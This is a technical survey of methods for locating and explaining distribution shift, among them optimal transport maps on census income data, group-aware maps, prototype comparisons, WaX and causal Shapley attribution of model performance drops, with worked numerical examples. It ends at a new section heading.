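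The collection includes the energy, gas and COVID-19 data on which the score test failed when they were kept in their original order. DataFix's results on these data don't show that it can handle drift, because Barrabés and colleagues split each dataset at random into two halves and corrupted one of them, and a random split removes drift just as shuffling does. DataFix may well fail on the data in their original order, because a classifier would pick up the drift too. Barrabés and colleagues also say that DataFix is too slow for live streams. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) addresses the speed with a neural network trained in advance on many datasets, which can locate shifted features in new data without retraining.

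DataFix can also replace the corrupted values with ones that its classifier labels as source data. On a dataset about molecules, a model trained only on repaired features reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the original values. Such repair is useful for merging two hospital databases when one has a badly processed column. It is much less useful for a guarded site, because the repaired readings are guesses based on the neighbouring sensors' readings, which the operator already has, and they can't show what happened only at the captured sensor.

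### Looking for the features that drive the rest

*Entropic Projection Alignment* uses yet another definition, which suits a changing population better than a broken sensor. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, look for a sparse shift, meaning that there is a small set of features S such that everything else keeps its old distribution once S is known:

Q(other features | S) = P(other features | S)

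To estimate accuracy without new labels, Chen, Zaharia and Zou assumed a version of this condition that includes the outcome. The shifted features are the smallest set S that satisfies it.

One can find the set of features that explains the shift by reweighting the source data. Suppose patients over 65 make up 20% of the source and 40% of the target. Each older source patient then counts double and each younger one counts 0.75 times, so the ages match. If blood pressure and everything else also match after reweighting, age alone explains the shift. If not, one tries another feature or a larger set. Amoukou and colleagues prove that this search finds the smallest such set if it is unique and the distributions can be compared exactly. Many weightings can match the same target figures, so they choose the one closest to equal weights to keep a few patients from dominating the result.

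The definitions can give opposite answers about the same data. One comparison with the replayed sensor is a hypothetical hospital whose patients get older. Blood pressure and the number of prescriptions rise only because they depend on age, and most of the hospital's other features are unrelated to age.

| Method | Sensor 1 replayed | Patients get older |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal tests | No sensor | Age, blood pressure, prescriptions |
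| Conditional tests | All three sensors, with sensor 1 highest | Age |
| Smallest set to remove (DataFix) | Sensor 1 | Age, blood pressure, prescriptions |
| Smallest set that explains the rest (sparse shift) | All three sensors | Age |

The conditional tests do surprisingly well in the hospital example. Suppose age, blood pressure and prescriptions have the same correlations of 0.9 as the sensors, and average age rises by one standard deviation while the other two averages rise by 0.9 standard deviations. All three marginals shift, but the score statistics are 2 for age and exactly 0 for the others, because blood pressure and prescriptions are what one would expect at the new ages.

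DataFix correctly reports all three columns, because the higher blood pressures remain after age is removed. Someone merging the two datasets needs to know about all three, but someone who wants to know what happened at the hospital needs only age. In the sensor network, the sparse-shift definition is the unhelpful one. No single sensor or pair of sensors explains the new behaviour of the rest, so the smallest set is the whole network. An operator therefore has to decide whether a broken feature or a changed population is more likely before choosing a method, and can't tell which from the alarm.

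Amoukou and colleagues tested their search on data about incomes, home loans and health. They created shifts by splitting each dataset on one feature, for instance at the median age, and checked whether the search named that feature. In one group of shifts, it did so 71% of the time, against 60% for the better of two versions of Chen, Zaharia and Zou's method. In another group, where the share of each outcome also changed, the figures were 86% and 83%. These tests favour the method, since every shift was sparse by construction. Amoukou and colleagues did not score the explanations of real differences between US states and years, because nobody knows the right answers.

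Their program also checks less than their theorem requires, which is that the whole reweighted distribution match the target, including how features occur together. The program sorts each feature into ten bins and compares the features one at a time. A replay attack leaves all of those histograms unchanged, so by this comparison the source data already match the target before any reweighting, and the program finds no shift to explain.

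## Comparing men's and women's incomes in census data with transport maps

A method can correctly identify which features changed without showing how they changed. An operator who learns only that income differs between two datasets doesn't know whether it rose or fell, or for whom. A transport map can describe these changes as a set of moves from the source data to the target data.

Kulinski and Inouye try such maps on the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census. They use three features: age, education (coded roughly in years) and whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The source data are the men and the target data are the women. This compares two populations at the same time, not one population in two periods, so when the map "moves" a man, it only links him to women somewhat like him. Kulinski and Inouye imagine the user as a researcher planning a social programme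 against gender inequality who wants to know where to focus it.

### Finding a simple map

Optimal transport considers every map T that turns the source distribution p exactly into the target distribution q, and picks the one with the lowest average cost:

minimize E[c(x, T(x))] over all T such that T(x) has distribution q

The cost c is usually the squared distance that a point moves. For two samples of equal size, the solution is a one-to-one pairing of source points with target points. That gives the researcher a separate move for every man in the census, which explains very little. Kulinski and Inouye therefore search only a set Ω of simple maps. A simple map can rarely turn p into q exactly, so they replace that requirement with a penalty:

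minimize E[c(x, T(x))] + λ φ(T(p), q) over all T in Ω

Here φ measures the mismatch between the moved points and the target data, and λ sets how heavily mismatch counts. Recalculating φ for every candidate map is slow, so they calculate the unrestricted pairing once, then penalize each moved point for its distance from its partner. They prove that this penalty is never smaller than the true mismatch.

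One type of simple map, the k-sparse map, changes at most k features. The program picks the k features whose averages differ most between the datasets. It then changes those features in every point, either by adding the difference in averages or by copying the values from the point's partner.

The other type, the k-cluster map, moves each of k groups by its own fixed amount. For the census data, the program works as follows:

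1. Rescale each feature by its standard deviation among the men.
2. Find the pairing of men with women that has the smallest total squared distance.
3. Treat each pair as a single point with six coordinates, three for the man and three for the woman, and sort these points into k clusters.
4. In each cluster, subtract the average man from the average woman. The result is the cluster's move.

Clustering the men and the women separately would be simpler, but the two sets of clusters might not correspond.

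### How much of a shift a map explains

Kulinski and Inouye score a map by how much of the distance between the datasets it removes:

PercentExplained = 1 − W²(T(p), q) / W²(p, q)

W² is the squared Wasserstein distance. For two samples of equal size, it is the average squared distance between paired points, using the pairing that minimizes this average. A map that moves nothing scores 0%, and one that reproduces the target exactly scores 100%.

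Suppose the source data are {0, 0, 10, 10} and the target data are {2, 2, 9, 9}. The best pairing moves the low points up by 2 and the high points down by 1, so W² = (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The means are 5 and 5.5, so a single mean shift adds 0.5 to every point and gives {0.5, 0.5, 10.5, 10.5}. Each point is then 1.5 from its partner, which leaves a W² of 2.25, so the shift explains 1 − 2.25/2.5 = 10%. A map with two clusters can add 2 to the low points and subtract 1 from the high ones, which explains 100%.

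An operator can raise k until the score stops improving much. In a dataset of breast tumours with nine measurements each, shifting the averages of four explained 50% of the difference between benign and malignant tumours, and shifting all nine explained nearly 80%. The score doesn't show what accounts for the rest. It also doesn't show that the clusters are meaningful, because the program returns k clusters even when the data have no natural groups. Kulinski and Inouye assume that a smaller k is easier to understand and leave user tests out of scope.

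### The income gap

On average, the women were about 20 percentage points less likely than the men to earn more than $50,000. Kulinski and Inouye settle on a map with four clusters, because further clusters add little. In one cluster, which they describe as middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, the share of high earners falls from nearly 100% among the men to 38% among the women. They conclude that the gap is widest there and that the programme could concentrate on this group. (The cluster's education value is 12, while Babbar and colleagues use 13 for a bachelor's degree in the same data, so even the label is uncertain.)

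The fall to 38% is less informative than it looks. Income is one of the features that define the clusters, so this cluster consists almost entirely of men who earn more than $50,000. Babbar and colleagues count 291 such earners per 1,000 men and 101 per 1,000 women. In a one-to-one pairing, at most 101 of those 291 men, or 35%, can be paired with a high-earning woman. If the cluster holds most of the high-earning men, as seems likely, its share of high earners has to fall to about 35%.

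Suppose women at every age and level of education were a third as likely as comparable men to earn that much. The map would still show a steep fall in a cluster of middle-aged graduates, because high-earning men tend to be older and better educated. To find where women do worst relative to similar men, the researcher would have to compare P(income | age, education) for the two sexes.

The result also depends on the units. Based on the spread of ages and incomes that Babbar and colleagues report, crossing the $50,000 line counts as much as an age difference of about 29 years once the features are rescaled, but only as much as one year in raw units. For example, two men, a high earner aged 40 and a low earner aged 42, might be paired with two women, a low earner aged 40 and a high earner aged 42. In raw units, the optimal pairing matches their ages and changes both incomes, while after rescaling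 it matches their incomes and changes both ages.

Kulinski and Inouye acknowledge that a map can mislead if the scaling doesn't match what the operator expects, and they point out that other costs can replace squared distance. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, learn the cost from examples. They start from a few points whose positions before and after a shift are both known, summarize those moves in a matrix Σ (the average of each move multiplied by its own transpose), and define the distance as

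d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ (I + ηΣ)⁻¹ (x − y))

This shortens distances in the directions that the tracked points moved. If they all moved 10 units along one feature and η is 0.03, distances along that feature shrink by half. Tracking a limited number of birds was enough to make the method's migration routes more plausible. Tracking can't help with the census data, though, because no man in the data has a known female counterpart.

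The 38% also doesn't mean that most of these men would have lost their high incomes if they had been women. The people in a pair may differ in occupation, working hours and anything else outside the three features.

### Comments and tissue slides

Kulinski and Inouye apply k-sparse maps to online comments, using each word's count as a feature. Comparing average counts gives a list of nearly 30,000 words with no obvious cutoff. The words "man", "men" and "woman" explain 10.8% of the difference between comments about women and comments about men if each comment takes the word counts of the comment it is paired with, but only 2.6% if every comment changes by the same amount. With ten words, the figures are 16.8% and 2.8%.

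They also compare harmless comments with toxic ones and infer that toxic comments tend to target individuals, because some singular words are more common in them and some plural words are rarer. The evidence for this is thin, because the ten words they list explain only about 10 to 12% of the difference, and the plural word "people" is also more common in toxic comments.

For images, they show examples instead of simple maps. They trained StarGAN, an image generator, to redraw tissue slides from five hospitals in one another's style. The redrawn pairs showed that each hospital stains its slides in its own consistent way, so they recommend varying the colours when training a model for new hospitals. The same type of generator changed hair colour convincingly in celebrity photographs, but it couldn't turn people wearing hats into bald people. Because the generator can fail to reproduce some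 changes, an operator who sees only a change of colour in the redrawn slides can't rule out a change in the tissue itself.

### Maps that fail within groups

A transport map can fit the data well overall but fit some subgroups less well. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (Stein, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used k-cluster maps to turn low earners in the Adult data into high earners. In one illustration, the map reduced the distance between the two groups by 87% overall but by only 73.6% among women, and it changed the recorded sex of 24.5% of the people. A policymaker who wants to raise low incomes can't use a map that changes people's sex. Such maps can also be fragile. In another illustration, a small perturbation of the source data made the map change the sex of a further 11.7% of people.

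Their remedy is to calculate PercentExplained separately for each group, so that moved women are compared only with women in the target data, and to look for the map that does best in its worst group:

maximize min over groups g of PercentExplained(g)

The result is still one map for everyone, with as many clusters as before. In the first illustration, this map reduced the distance by 86.6% overall and by 81.8% among women. The table lists PercentExplained for the main experiments, which used more features and four types of data.

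| Data | Overall: ordinary map | Overall: group-aware map | Worst group: ordinary map | Worst group: group-aware map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 24.9% | 24.3% | 6.1% | 21.9% |
| Breast tumours | 85.4% | 84.5% | 53.3% | 73.2% |
| Online comments | 12.7% | 6.2% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Animal photographs | 4.5% | 12.3% | −16.6% | −4.7% |

The group-aware map has almost the same overall fit as the ordinary map for the census and tumour data, but only half the fit for the comments. The negative scores for the photographs mean that both maps left one group further from its target than before. The ordinary map turned a cluster of antelopes into porcupines, with the instruction to remove "horns" from the captions and add "spiky".

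In the census data, the ordinary map changed the sex of about 15% of people, and the group-aware map changed nobody's. The group-aware map still isn't a plan of action, because in the illustration it changed education and age, and no policy can change a person's age. Stein and colleagues also found that the results depend on the choice of groups, and that the worst-case sensitivity to small perturbations sometimes increased. They warn that a plausible but wrong explanation creates an illusion of understanding.

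### Groups that change size

A one-to-one pairing has to use every point, so when one group shrinks and another grows, the change in size appears in the map as movement between the groups. Suppose the target in the four-number example were {2, 9, 9, 9}. The low group still moved up by 2 and the high group down by 1, but there are now one low point and three high ones. The best pairing sends one 0 to 2 and the other 0 to 9. The two-cluster map averages these two moves, so it shifts the low group up by 5.5, to a value that doesn't occur in the target, yet PercentExplained is 72%.

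Babbar and colleagues demonstrate the problem with six clusters of 60 points each. The cluster centres lie on a circle of radius 10 in the source data and radius 20 in the target data. The k-cluster map was almost perfect when the clusters kept their sizes, but it no longer matched each cluster to its counterpart when the sizes became unequal.

Their alternative is to compare both datasets with a set of prototypes, which are typical examples that an analyst chooses or a program learns. They assign each point to its nearest prototype, then compare the share of points at each prototype and the average distance to it. With prototypes at 0 and 10 in the modified example, the low prototype's share falls from 50% to 25%, while the average distance rises from 0 to 2 at the low prototype and from 0 to 1 at the high one. This correctly separates the change in group size from the movement, but the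 distance doesn't show the direction of movement, so the output would be the same if the low group had moved down by 2 instead.

For the census data, the nine prototypes combine three ages with three levels of education, and a small decision tree gives each a typical income. Far fewer women than men were near the prototype of a middle-aged, high-earning graduate, but the average distances were similar. This agrees with Kulinski and Inouye's cluster but doesn't imply that anyone moved. Because the prototype also includes a high income, this comparison can't show whether the income gap is wider for graduates than for other people.

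When someone controls one of the datasets, prototypes can help them decide more specifically what to change. Babbar and colleagues compared 16,058 real pulse recordings from smartwatches with 3,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic data had too few recordings near two of the prototypes and too many near a third. The researchers suggest adding more varied noise to the generator, but they did not test whether this makes the synthetic recordings more realistic.

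Another tool in their collection looks for influential examples. It asks which people one would have to remove from the women's data so that age and education matter for predicting income in the same way as in the men's. The program works in four steps:

1. Fit many nearly optimal decision trees to resampled versions of each dataset.
2. For each person, average how much each feature contributes to the trees' predictions.
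3. Train a classifier to tell the men's contributions from the women's.
4. Find the women whose removal would change the classifier's performance most in the direction that makes the two datasets harder to tell apart.

The top 50 women, about 1% of the women's data, were 46 years old on average and highly educated, but only 12 of them (24%) earned more than $50,000. Babbar and colleagues conclude that a few educated women with low incomes account for much of the difference in how education predicts income. Although 24% is more than twice the rate among all women, the group stands out because its incomes are low for its level of education. In a separate test on credit data, the ranking of influential examples stayed similar when the researchers resampled one of the datasets.

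*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) also works with proportions instead of movement, but it explains the change in a model's average prediction. Suppose a bank's model gives a 20% chance of approval to applicants without a job, 40% to those with a low-paid job and 80% to those with a well-paid one. The share of applicants with a job rises from 50% to 70%, and the share of workers who are well paid rises from 40% to 60%. The average prediction then rises from 38% to 50.8%. Changing employment first adds 7.2 points, and changing it second adds 8.8. Employment's Shapley value is the average of the two, 8 points, and pay accounts for the other 4.8.

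For a model that isn't a single decision tree, ShapShift finds a tree that accounts for most of the change and reports the rest as unexplained. In 250 comparisons between US states and years, the unexplained part averaged less than 6%. Bewley and colleagues also adapted Kulinski and Inouye's maps to the same task. The median correlation between each factor's stated contribution and the effect of changing that factor alone was 0.998 for ShapShift, 0.875 for k-cluster maps and 0.755 for k-sparse maps. The comparison somewhat favours ShapShift, since Kulinski and Inouye designed their maps to explain data, not predictions. A k-cluster explanation contained up to 301 numbers, against 20 to 35 for ShapShift. A k-sparse explanation contained only seven, but it didn't show how the features had changed.

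### Dividing the distance among features

Another recent method keeps the pairing but doesn't try to summarize it as a map. WaX, by Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, divides the Wasserstein distance itself among features or data points. With squared distances, the share of feature i is

Rᵢ = (average of (xᵢ − yᵢ)² over all pairs) / W

and the shares add up to W. One can divide the distance among points in the same way. In the original four-number example, the two low points account for 80% of the distance and the two high points for 20%.

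To test this, they compared hourly measurements from one time of day with those from another. Readings from the same day gave the true change in each feature, but the program received the two hours from different sets of days, so its input contained no matched pairs. The table shows how closely each method's output matched the true changes for readings six hours apart, where 1 is a perfect match.

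| Data | WaX | Difference in averages | Domain classifier (better of two versions) | Equal credit to every feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Household appliances | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Electricity use | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

The domain classifier did worst throughout, because the features that best separate two datasets need not be the ones that changed most. An operator who reads a classifier's weights as a description of the change could therefore misidentify what changed, even when the classifier detects the shift reliably. On the electricity data, though, WaX did worse than giving every feature equal credit. A variant that compares every source point with every target point did better there but worse on the other two datasets. Naumann and colleagues stress that WaX explains the transport model and not the real process, so if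 the pairing depends on arbitrary units, the feature shares will too.

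## Dividing a performance drop among causes: a brain-lesion model at a new hospital

WaX divides the distance between two datasets, but an operator whose model has become less accurate needs to divide the loss of accuracy. For example, a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI scans can do worse at a new hospital because the scanner produces different images, or because the radiologists there outline lesions differently from those who labelled the training data. If only the radiologists differ, the model may be working as well as ever but judged by a different standard. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova et al., 2025) tries to work out how much of a drop comes from the images and how much from the outlines.

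They used scans of 53 patients from four centres, with lesion outlines drawn by seven annotators. Their causal graph has an arrow from the scanner to the image, and arrows from the image and the annotator to the outline. The two mechanisms that can change are therefore acquisition, P(image | scanner), and annotation, P(outline | image, annotator). In one experiment they trained a model on one annotator's outlines and tested it against the other annotators'. In another they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth. The table shows how much of the performance drop they attributed to each mechanism, measured by the Dice score (how much two outlines overlap) and F1 (which balances misses against false alarms).

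| What the researchers changed | Measure | Due to annotation | Due to acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Dice | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Annotator | F1 | 12.8% ± 14.8% | 5.8% ± 12.3% |
| Centre | Dice | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |
| Centre | F1 | 8.4% ± 9.8% | 14.2% ± 12.9% |

In every row, the larger share goes to the mechanism that the researchers meant to change. But the spread is larger than the share in all but one case. If the spreads are standard deviations and the shares follow a bell curve, about one pair of annotators in five would have a negative annotation share, meaning that the change of annotator appeared to improve performance. Acquisition should also have had almost no share in the annotator experiment, but by F1 its share is nearly half that of annotation. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have labelled different patients or changed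 their habits over time.

They advise hospitals to standardize annotation when protocols differ and to harmonize scanners when the scanner is new. They did not test whether either remedy closes the performance gap. They also call for checks on synthetic data where the right answer is known.

### Swapping one mechanism at a time

Budhathoki and colleagues developed the method to explain changes in data, not in a model's performance. With PAⱼ for the direct causes of Xⱼ, their split into causal mechanisms is

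P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ)

They then replace source mechanisms with target mechanisms one at a time. Each replacement produces a population that may never have existed, such as patients scanned on the new machine but labelled by the old annotators. A mechanism's contribution is the change in the quantity of interest when they replace it, but this change depends on which mechanisms they have already replaced.

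Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients at one hospital and 22% at another. Older patients make up 10% of patients at the first hospital and 30% at the second. The relation between inputs and outcomes also differs, so the error rate rises from 28% to 57% for older patients and falls from 8% to 7% for younger ones.

| | Source outcome relation | Target outcome relation |
|---|---|---|
| Source patients (10% older) | 10% | 12% |
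| Target patients (30% older) | 14% | 22% |

If the inputs change first, they add 4 points and the outcome relation adds 8. If the outcome relation changes first, it adds 2 points and the inputs add 10. Whichever changes second gets the 6 points that appear only when both change, because the second hospital has more of the patients for whom the model got worse. The Shapley values are therefore (4 + 10)/2 = 7 points for the inputs and (8 + 2)/2 = 5 for the outcome relation.

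With n mechanisms, the Shapley value of mechanism i is

φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The sum runs over every set T of other mechanisms, and v(T) is the change from replacing only the mechanisms in T. The shares always add up to the total change. Ten mechanisms require 1,024 combinations, so larger problems need approximations.

The error reduction from repairing one cause can differ from that cause's Shapley share. In the example, restoring the old outcome relation would lower the error from 22% to 14%, a reduction of 8 points, although its Shapley share is 5 points. Restoring the old mix of patients would lower the error by 10 points, although its share is 7. An operator who can make only one repair should compare these reductions instead of the Shapley shares.

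Budhathoki and colleagues applied the method to the census data on men's and women's incomes. In their graph, education influences occupation, and both influence income. They attributed almost all of the difference in the share of high earners to occupation given education, meaning that men and women with the same education do different jobs. Education, and income given education and occupation, contributed close to nothing.

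They also warn that sampling noise alone gives a mechanism a nonzero share even if the mechanism never changed, so they first test whether each mechanism changed. In simulations with the right type of model and 500 observations, the errors in all the shares added up to 0.29 on average, while the true shifts were between 1 and 5. More flexible models, which assume less about the data, did worse.

### Reweighting old cases to imitate new ones

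Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, applied the same idea to a model's performance. Here v(T) is the change in the model's average loss when only the mechanisms in T shift. Because nobody has data from the mixed populations, they reweight the source data to imitate them. The weight for one mechanism comes from two domain classifiers, one that receives the variable together with its causes and one that receives only the causes:

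weight = (odds of "target" given the variable and its causes) / (odds of "target" given the causes alone)

Suppose an image and its outline together look three times as likely to come from the target as from the source, while the image alone looks 1.5 times as likely. The weight for annotation is then 3/1.5 = 2, which means that outline is twice as common for that image at the new hospital as at the source.

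Gordaliza and colleagues describe only one classifier per mechanism, which takes the variable and its causes together. If their program omits the division, a change in the images will also affect the weights for annotation. That could explain part of the share attributed to annotation when only the centre was supposed to change.

Zhang and colleagues tested their version on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the Midwestern United States and used 250 patients from the South as the target. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, was 0.0366 higher in the South. They attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to the age distribution. After they added older patients to the Midwestern training data, performance in the South improved by 10.8% and the gap between the regions shrank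 by 36.6%. Adding these patients worked better than retraining on the merged data or on the 250 southern patients alone.

That is fairly good evidence that an attribution can point to a useful repair. But the researchers had created the shift themselves by removing some of the older Midwestern patients, so they knew more were available, whereas a real hospital may have none to add.

### Inputs that only one dataset contains

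Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that everything that can occur in the target must also occur in the source. Suppose the first hospital had no older patients. The error on the new patient mix under the old outcome relation would be 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × e, where e is the error on older patients under that relation. Nobody can measure e, so the result could be anything from 5.6% to 35.6%.

Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that this problem is general. The usual measure of outcome shift averages the difference between the source and target versions of P(Y|X) over one dataset's inputs. If some of those inputs never occur in the other dataset, that dataset's P(Y|X) is arbitrary for them, and so is the average. The lesion model may well have this problem, because if the new scanner produces a contrast that none of the old scanners did, no weighting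 of the old images can match the new ones.

DISDE, by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compares outcomes only on inputs that both datasets contain. If p and q are the densities of the source and target inputs, the shared distribution is

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is large where both datasets have many cases and zero where either has none. A single domain classifier provides the weights: each source point counts in proportion to its probability of being target data, and each target point in proportion to its probability of being source data. The method then splits the change in error into three steps:

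1. Move from the source inputs to the shared inputs, keeping the source outcome relation.
2. Switch to the target outcome relation on the shared inputs.
3. Move from the shared inputs to the target inputs, keeping the target outcome relation.

In the original example, older patients make up 16% of the shared distribution. The error rises from 10% to 11.2%, then to 15%, then to 22%. The first and last increases come from the inputs, which account for 1.2 + 7 = 8.2 points, and the middle one comes from the outcome shift, which accounts for 3.8. The corresponding Shapley shares are 7 and 5.

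If the first hospital had no older patients, its error would be 8%, and the three steps would contribute 0, −1 and 15 points. The 15 points could mean that the model was never accurate for older patients, or that their outcomes are different at the new hospital. The data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, and DISDE isn't designed to separate them.

Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to outcome shift (standard error about 1), and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two input steps. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. An outcome shift can be a sign of a missing column, which may cost much less to collect than thousands of new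 labels.

They also trained models on data with too many young people. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the third step accounted for almost all of the 17-point drop, and collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, the first step contributed 2 points and the third step 5, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues take the first step's larger contribution in this second case as a sign that reweighting may be enough. But the third step still contributed more than twice as much as the first, so an operator might easily have paid for new data instead.

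DISDE can also help explain why a remedy failed. On satellite images, Cai and colleagues studied a technique that learns features that look alike in both datasets. With ordinary training, about 7.4 points of the drop came from shifted features and almost none from changes in outcomes given those features. With the technique, shifted features accounted for only 1.7 points, but changes in outcomes given the features accounted for 5.3, so the total drop hardly changed.

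Chen and Xia propose a measure that is well defined even without overlap. They pair source points with nearby target points using a version of optimal transport, and compare the outcomes within each pair. But the measure counts some ordinary differences between patients as outcome shift. If a 50-year-old from the source is paired with a 70-year-old from the target, their risks will usually differ because of age, even if the relation between age and risk hasn't changed.

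### Wrong arrows and hidden causes

All causal attributions depend on the causal graph. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a model predicts Y as a multiple of X. Suppose it predicts 0.8X, and the averages of X and Y both rise from 0 to 5. The average squared error rises by 1 whether X causes Y or Y causes X, but the whole rise is attributed to the mechanism of whichever variable is the cause, and we can't tell which that is from the data.

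A wrong graph can also produce apparent causes whose effects cancel out. If the arrow from flu to fever is reversed in the winter flu example, the Shapley values are a loss of 3.4 points of accuracy for the change in fever and a gain of 3.4 points for the change in flu risk given fever. An operator could waste time looking for two events when there was only one, which did not lower accuracy.

Hidden common causes are harder to handle. Suppose a hospital scans only its severely ill patients, who are half of the total. Of these, 40% return within a month, compared with 10% of the others. The records don't include severity. The hospital then starts scanning everyone. The return rate among scanned patients falls from 40% to 25%, although no patient's chance of returning has changed. Attribution based on these records would wrongly show a change in the outcome mechanism.

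Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Independence*, show that in such cases several sets of changed mechanisms can fit the same data. Sometimes an inequality rules one out. For two yes-or-no variables, if only the mechanism of X changed, then

P(Y = y, X = x | source) + P(Y = 1 − y, X = x | target) ≤ 1

In the hospital example, 20% of all source patients had a scan and returned. If only the scanning policy changed, patients like these would still have a scan and return, so the overall return rate couldn't fall below 20%. The actual rate of 25% is consistent with a change in policy alone or in both policy and outcomes. A rate of 15% would break the inequality, since 0.20 + 0.85 = 1.05 exceeds 1, and would prove that the outcome mechanism had changed.

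For larger systems, Rahman and colleagues fit neural networks to both datasets while keeping one mechanism the same in both. If no fit succeeds, that mechanism must have changed. On faults in two software applications, their method ranked the true cause first in 88% and 78% of cases, compared with 75% and 71% for the best competing methods. It identifies the changed mechanisms but doesn't divide a drop in performance among them.

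A data fault can mislead an attribution in much the same way, as the new LDH kit could have. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed database join that records active customers as inactive, an error that also looks like outcome shift.

### Making the estimates more reliable

Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, reduce two of these problems. They need only an order in which causes come before effects, not the full graph. They also combine reweighting with regression, so that one can correct the other. For a single set of inputs X, their estimate of the average outcome with target inputs and the source outcome relation is

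E_target[g(X)] + E_source[a(X) (Y − g(X))]

Here g(X) is a prediction of Y learned from the source data, and a(X) is the weight that makes source inputs resemble target inputs. The second term corrects the errors of the first.

The same formula works for a model's error rate. In the example where 10% of source patients are older, the right answer is 14%. Suppose the regression is wrong and predicts an error rate of 10% for everyone, so the first term is 10%. The true rates are 2 points lower for younger patients and 18 points higher for older ones. With correct weights, the second term is then 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 18 = 4 points, and the total is 14%. If the regression is right but every weight is wrongly set to 1, the second term is zero and the total is again 14%. If both are wrong in these ways, the total is 10%.

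With several mechanisms, the method adds one such correction for each explanatory variable, and at each step it tolerates an error in either the regression or the weights, but not both. It also provides confidence intervals, which an operator needs to tell a real share from noise. In simulations with flexible models, it was generally at least as accurate as the better of the two methods alone. It still requires overlap and assumes that no hidden common cause differs between the datasets.

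Quintas-Martinez and colleagues applied it to US wages in 2015, using the same graph as Budhathoki and colleagues. Women earned $7.91 an hour less than men. Women's education narrowed the gap and their occupations widened it by slightly more, but most of the gap came from different wages for men and women with the same education and occupation. Budhathoki and colleagues had given this mechanism almost no share.

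The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the earlier data are from 1994 and record only whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. But in the 2015 data, female managers with college degrees earned $13.77 an hour less than their male counterparts. It would be surprising if no such gap existed in 1994, so the earlier result may partly reflect how it was estimated. A policymaker would have drawn very different conclusions from the two results, because the earlier one points to the jobs women do and the later one to what women earn in the same jobs as men.

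### Fixed orders instead of averages

*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) drops the Shapley average and uses only the order that replaces causes before their effects. Janzing also worked on the original Shapley method. In the example with older patients, this order gives 4 points to the inputs and 8 to the outcome shift.

Their own application is to changes in sales. Suppose a shop raises its price from $10 to $12, which by itself would cut sales from 100 units to 80. Demand also grows by 10 units at every price, so the shop sells 90, and revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,080. If the price changes first, it lowers revenue by $40, and the growth in demand then adds $120. The Shapley values are −$30 for the price and $110 for demand. A simple accounting rule that ignores the effect of price on sales gets both signs wrong, attributing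 a gain of $200 to the price and a loss of $120 to sales.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the Shapley value averages over causally impossible orders. This claim seems too strong, since demand can grow before a shop raises its price. In their simulations, they measure accuracy against the ordered contributions, so the results can't show that these contributions are the right quantity to estimate.

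The practical case for their method is better. They found that the full causal method was unreliable with about 30 daily observations, even with the right graph, and failed when the graph had wrong or missing arrows. It took minutes to run on 34 variables, and over ten minutes with confidence intervals. Their own method starts from the accounting rules and adds only a few well-supported causal arrows. It took 1.6 seconds in one application, and Amazon uses it for more than 130 metrics. Their method can't handle a metric that doesn't break down into sums, products or weighted averages, and the added arrows still have to be right.

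Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes a fixed sequence of checks for deciding what a bank should do when a credit model gets worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. The bank first checks that the decline is larger than sampling noise and exceeds its own limit. It then adjusts for changes in its products, and then in its customers, stopping as soon as the remaining decline is within the limit. Whatever is left at the end counts as deterioration of the model.

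Each component has a corresponding action. New products get separate monitoring, discontinued products drop out of the comparison, and a changed mix of existing products may require new approval cutoffs. These actions are more useful to an operator than a list of shares, though Wang tested the procedure only in simulations. The order of the steps also affects the decision. In the example with older patients, 8 of the 12 points would be attributed to the model in the final step, although 6 of those 8 arise only because the patient mix also changed.

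## Telling a change in disease frequency from a change in the images

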